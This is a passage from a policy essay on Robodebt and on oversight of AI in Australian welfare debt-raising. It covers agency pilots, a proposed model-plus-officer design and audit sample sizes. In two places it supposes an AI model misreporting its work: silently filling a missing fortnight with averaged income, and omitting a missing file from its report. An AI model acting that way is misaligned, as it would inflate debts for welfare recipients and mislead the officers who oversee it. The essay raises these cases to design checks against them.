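These commitments are sensible but have two gaps. The promise that a person will make the final decision covers AI but not fixed-rule automation, so it would not have applied to Robodebt. The statement also does not specify what result would trigger a pause. The official accountable for AI is the general manager for telecommunication modernisation, automation and architecture. Someone in that job may well be under pressure to deliver the systems they would need to stop, so an official outside the programme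 should also have the power to stop those systems.

In 2025 officials told a Senate hearing that the agency had piloted AI to search a backlog of potential debts for cases likely to end with no debt. They said about 7 per cent of determinations end that way. Managers gave the cases to junior staff because such cases are among the easiest to resolve, according to Information Age's *Centrelink defends AI pilots*. Another pilot looked for disaster relief claims that might involve identity theft, and staff checked those claims before payment.

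Information Age's *Centrelink trials AI to detect fraud, prioritise debts* noted that both pilots used machine learning, unlike Robodebt. Sorting a queue is much safer than raising a debt, because an officer still examines the case. The sorting can still influence the officer, who may assume that a case the model did not mark as likely "no debt" probably does involve a debt. A model trained on past decisions could also learn to reproduce unlawful outcomes, because Centrelink calculated millions of older debts by unlawful income apportionment. Welfare advocate Tom Studans asked which characteristics the pilot used to identify a likely "no debt" case, and the agency should publish the answer.

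Accounts of the trials are not entirely consistent. Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence (AI) use* says its trials use no systems with live customer data, yet officials described staff working through cases that the debt pilot had sorted. The agency may have used a copy of the backlog or changed its practice later, but an outsider cannot tell.

Its chief executive, David Hazlehurst, said at the hearing that there were no current plans to use AI to decide entitlements. The minister, Katy Gallagher, added that this would first require a government decision. By September 2026, Thorpe was describing agents that could work behind staff and help them, but also asking "Who's responsible for the agent deployment?" and how to check work done at machine speed. The agency needs answers to both questions before it gives agents any part in debt cases.

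According to a machine-written summary in APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*, the department uses AI mainly for office work such as summarising documents, does not use it for activities that significantly affect individuals, and has people check every output. In January 2026, the department's *AI Transparency Statement* listed the process for assessing AI uses as still in development, with a deadline of 1 December.

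The ATO's February 2026 transparency statement does not count rules-based analytics as AI. That definition is technically reasonable, but a safeguard that applies only to AI would not cover a future scheme that ran on fixed rules, as Robodebt did.

Fixed rules still cause problems in welfare. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations planned to resume some of its most severe automated penalties for jobseekers in late October 2026. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reports that the department had begun suspending them more than two years earlier, because its computer system made many errors and it had not carried out social security policy properly. Officials said they were fixing the software and training staff better, but advocates replied that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

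A public servants' union told a federal inquiry in October that 98 per cent of those at a 400-person meeting had voted to pause automated decisions in complex cases until the government had a clear, mandatory framework, according to The Queenslander's *Burnout warning as AI rolled out for public servants* (2026). People who attend a union meeting may not represent the whole workforce. Union leader Rebecca Fawcett also warned governments not to mistake the extra capacity AI gives staff for budget savings. Robodebt supports that warning, because DHS promised savings before it knew whether the method worked.

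### A model that reads payslips and proposes debts

Suppose an agency wants to use a model to investigate differences between declared and reported income. In the safest design, the model finds the pay and dates on each payslip, a fixed program applies the statutory formula, and an officer decides whether to raise a debt.

This limits the problem Andrews identified. The reading may vary, but the same figures always produce the same debt, and a lawyer can check the formula in advance. The High Court ruled in 2026 that pay no one can match to the days worked counts in the fortnight the person received it, and the program must also follow that ruling.

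| Task | Who may complete it |
| --- | --- |
| Sort documents and identify missing payslips | The model |
| Close a case where the records show no overpayment | The model, if the law allows it, with random checks |
| Demand records from an employer | An officer, using a draft from the model |
| Raise or increase a debt | An officer who has opened the payslips |
| Add a penalty or begin collection | An officer, as a separate decision |
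| Approve a new model version or set of instructions | A named senior official, after testing and legal advice |

The model may close a case without human review because a wrong closure costs the government money but doesn't lead to anyone getting a false bill. Auditors should still check some closed cases, including to find people the agency underpaid.

Take a casual worker who declared $200 in each of four fortnights. With the invented rates from the earlier example, a full benefit of $500 and a 50-cent reduction for each dollar above $100, the agency paid $450 each time. The model finds records for three of the fortnights:

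| Fortnight | Income in the records | Correct benefit | Paid | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $300 | $400 | $450 | Overpaid $50 |
| 2 | $0 | $500 | $450 | Underpaid $50 |
| 3 | $700 | $200 | $450 | Overpaid $250 |
| 4 | No record | Unknown | $450 | No finding |

The proposed debt is $300, and the model flags the $50 underpayment for the officer. Fortnight 4 adds nothing until someone obtains the record.

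A model might fill the gap with $333, the average of the other three fortnights. That would add $67 to the debt and look reasonable in the table, but it would reintroduce income averaging without anyone having instructed the model to do so.

To prevent this, each proposal should carry:

- the income for every fortnight on benefit, with a link to the exact place in the payslip or payroll record
- a blank wherever there is no record, never an estimate
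- the program's calculation for each fortnight
- any evidence against the debt, including the recipient's explanation and conflicting documents
- the versions of the model, its instructions and the program

The program should reject any figure that does not appear in the linked document. This check catches invented numbers but not real ones taken from the wrong line, such as a year-to-date total recorded as one fortnight's pay, so the officer has to look at the payslips. To avoid accepting the model's figures by default, the officer could enter the figures from two or three payslips before seeing the model's version. This takes a few minutes per case and also gives a running measure of how often the model misreads a document.

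The officer signs the debt, and the notice gives their contact details. To review the debt effectively, the officer needs the evidence, legal knowledge, time and authority. A senior official signs for the method as a whole, because no single case officer can tell whether a new version has started making more mistakes. The stop conditions should apply to the model as they would to a fixed rule.

The notice should come from the fixed program too. The Australasian Society for Computers and Law and UNSW Allens Hub drafted a model letter for Robodebt that states the rule, the evidence and the assumptions behind the debt. It would have told recipients that the department had assumed their average income was consistent over the period. A program can fill in such a letter from the table, but a model writing its own reasons might leave out an important assumption.

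Stewart would go further and let people change the inputs to see whether the decision changes. A recipient could enter a different income for one fortnight and see how the debt changed. The claimant in the earlier example, who lost a job halfway through the year, could have entered zero for the 13 fortnights on benefit and seen the $5,850 debt disappear.

### How many cases to audit

Scattered errors call for random checks. If auditors choose cases at random and recognise every error they see, then:

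> chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − share of cases that are wrong)^(number of cases checked)

The table shows how many cases auditors need to check for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. The hours are based on three hours per full check, as in the earlier staffing example.

| Share of proposed debts that are wrong | Cases to check | Staff hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
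| 10 per cent | 29 | 87 |
| 5 per cent | 59 | 177 |
| 1 per cent | 299 | 897 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 | 8,985 |

Checking 59 cases takes little work, but finding no errors in them only makes an error rate of 5 per cent or more unlikely. At 20,000 proposals a week, an error rate of 1 per cent would still affect 200 people a week, so an agency working at that scale should check at least 299 cases. If auditors recognise only three-quarters of the errors, the required samples rise from 59 to 79 and from 299 to 398. The agency should start a new sample after every system update, because results for the old version may not apply to the new one.

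A random sample can miss errors that fall on a small group. Suppose 5 per cent of recipients have two employers, and the model gets half of their cases wrong and everyone else's right, so that 2.5 per cent of all cases are wrong. A random sample of 59 cases has about a 22 per cent chance of including none of the errors, while a sample of five cases from the two-employer group has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one. With averaging, the agency could tell from the rule which people to test, but with a model it has to guess at likely groups and keep a random sample to cover the groups it misses.

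None of this helps if auditors check only whether the software worked as designed. An auditor who checked the $5,850 debt that way would repeat DHS's averaging, get the same figure and pass the case. The auditor would also find an error rate of zero among all the other Robodebt debts that the software had calculated as designed, whether checking 59 of them or every one.

An auditor who opened the payslips would have found no income in any of the 13 fortnights. A debt therefore has to count as an error if it differs from what the law requires on the original evidence. Auditors could easily make the same mistake with a model. If they check only that the debt follows from the model's table of income, they will approve every debt that rests on a misread payslip.

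### How far the comparison holds

Robodebt holds lessons for AI even though dishonest officials contributed to it, because much of the failure needed no deceit. Withnell's false assurance helped remove DSS's objection, and no amount of testing would have made the assurance true. But the corruption inquiry cleared four of the six people it investigated. Managers also went ahead despite bad test results, and lawyers left advice in draft, both of which could easily happen at an agency using AI.

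The objection is right about sanctions, since the threat of a corruption finding may deter an official but not a model. The inquiry found that Withnell intended to mislead, whereas a model that fails to mention a missing file need not have intended to mislead anyone. An agency does not have to settle what the model intended, however, because in both cases it can protect itself by comparing the report with the original documents.

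The submission from the Australasian Society for Computers and Law and UNSW Allens Hub fairly describes Robodebt as an example of badly designed automation, not of the dangers of automation itself. People study the Scheme because it failed, so it cannot show how often automated systems fail or whether AI would do worse than the officers it replaced. A well-tested model that reads payslips could be more accurate than a tired officer with a target to meet. The signature would then matter less for accuracy than for holding someone responsible for the debt. The agency should still test whether officers who review the model's proposals correct more errors than they add.

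The remedy that would have been easiest in 2015 carries over least well to more capable AI systems. Reading the rule and trying it on a few invented workers would have been enough to expose the flaw in averaging. Similar tests can't show that a model is reliable, because its next error may come from a payslip format nobody tried. If a fixed program applies the formula, officials can still check that part this way. They have to check the rest by sampling, which takes more work and gives a less certain answer.

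More capable AI systems may also leave less time to intervene than Robodebt did. DHS sent letters week by week for more than three years after the online launch, and had many chances to stop. An AI agent with access to debt records could propose a year's worth of cases overnight, so it becomes more important to cap notices at the number officers can properly check.
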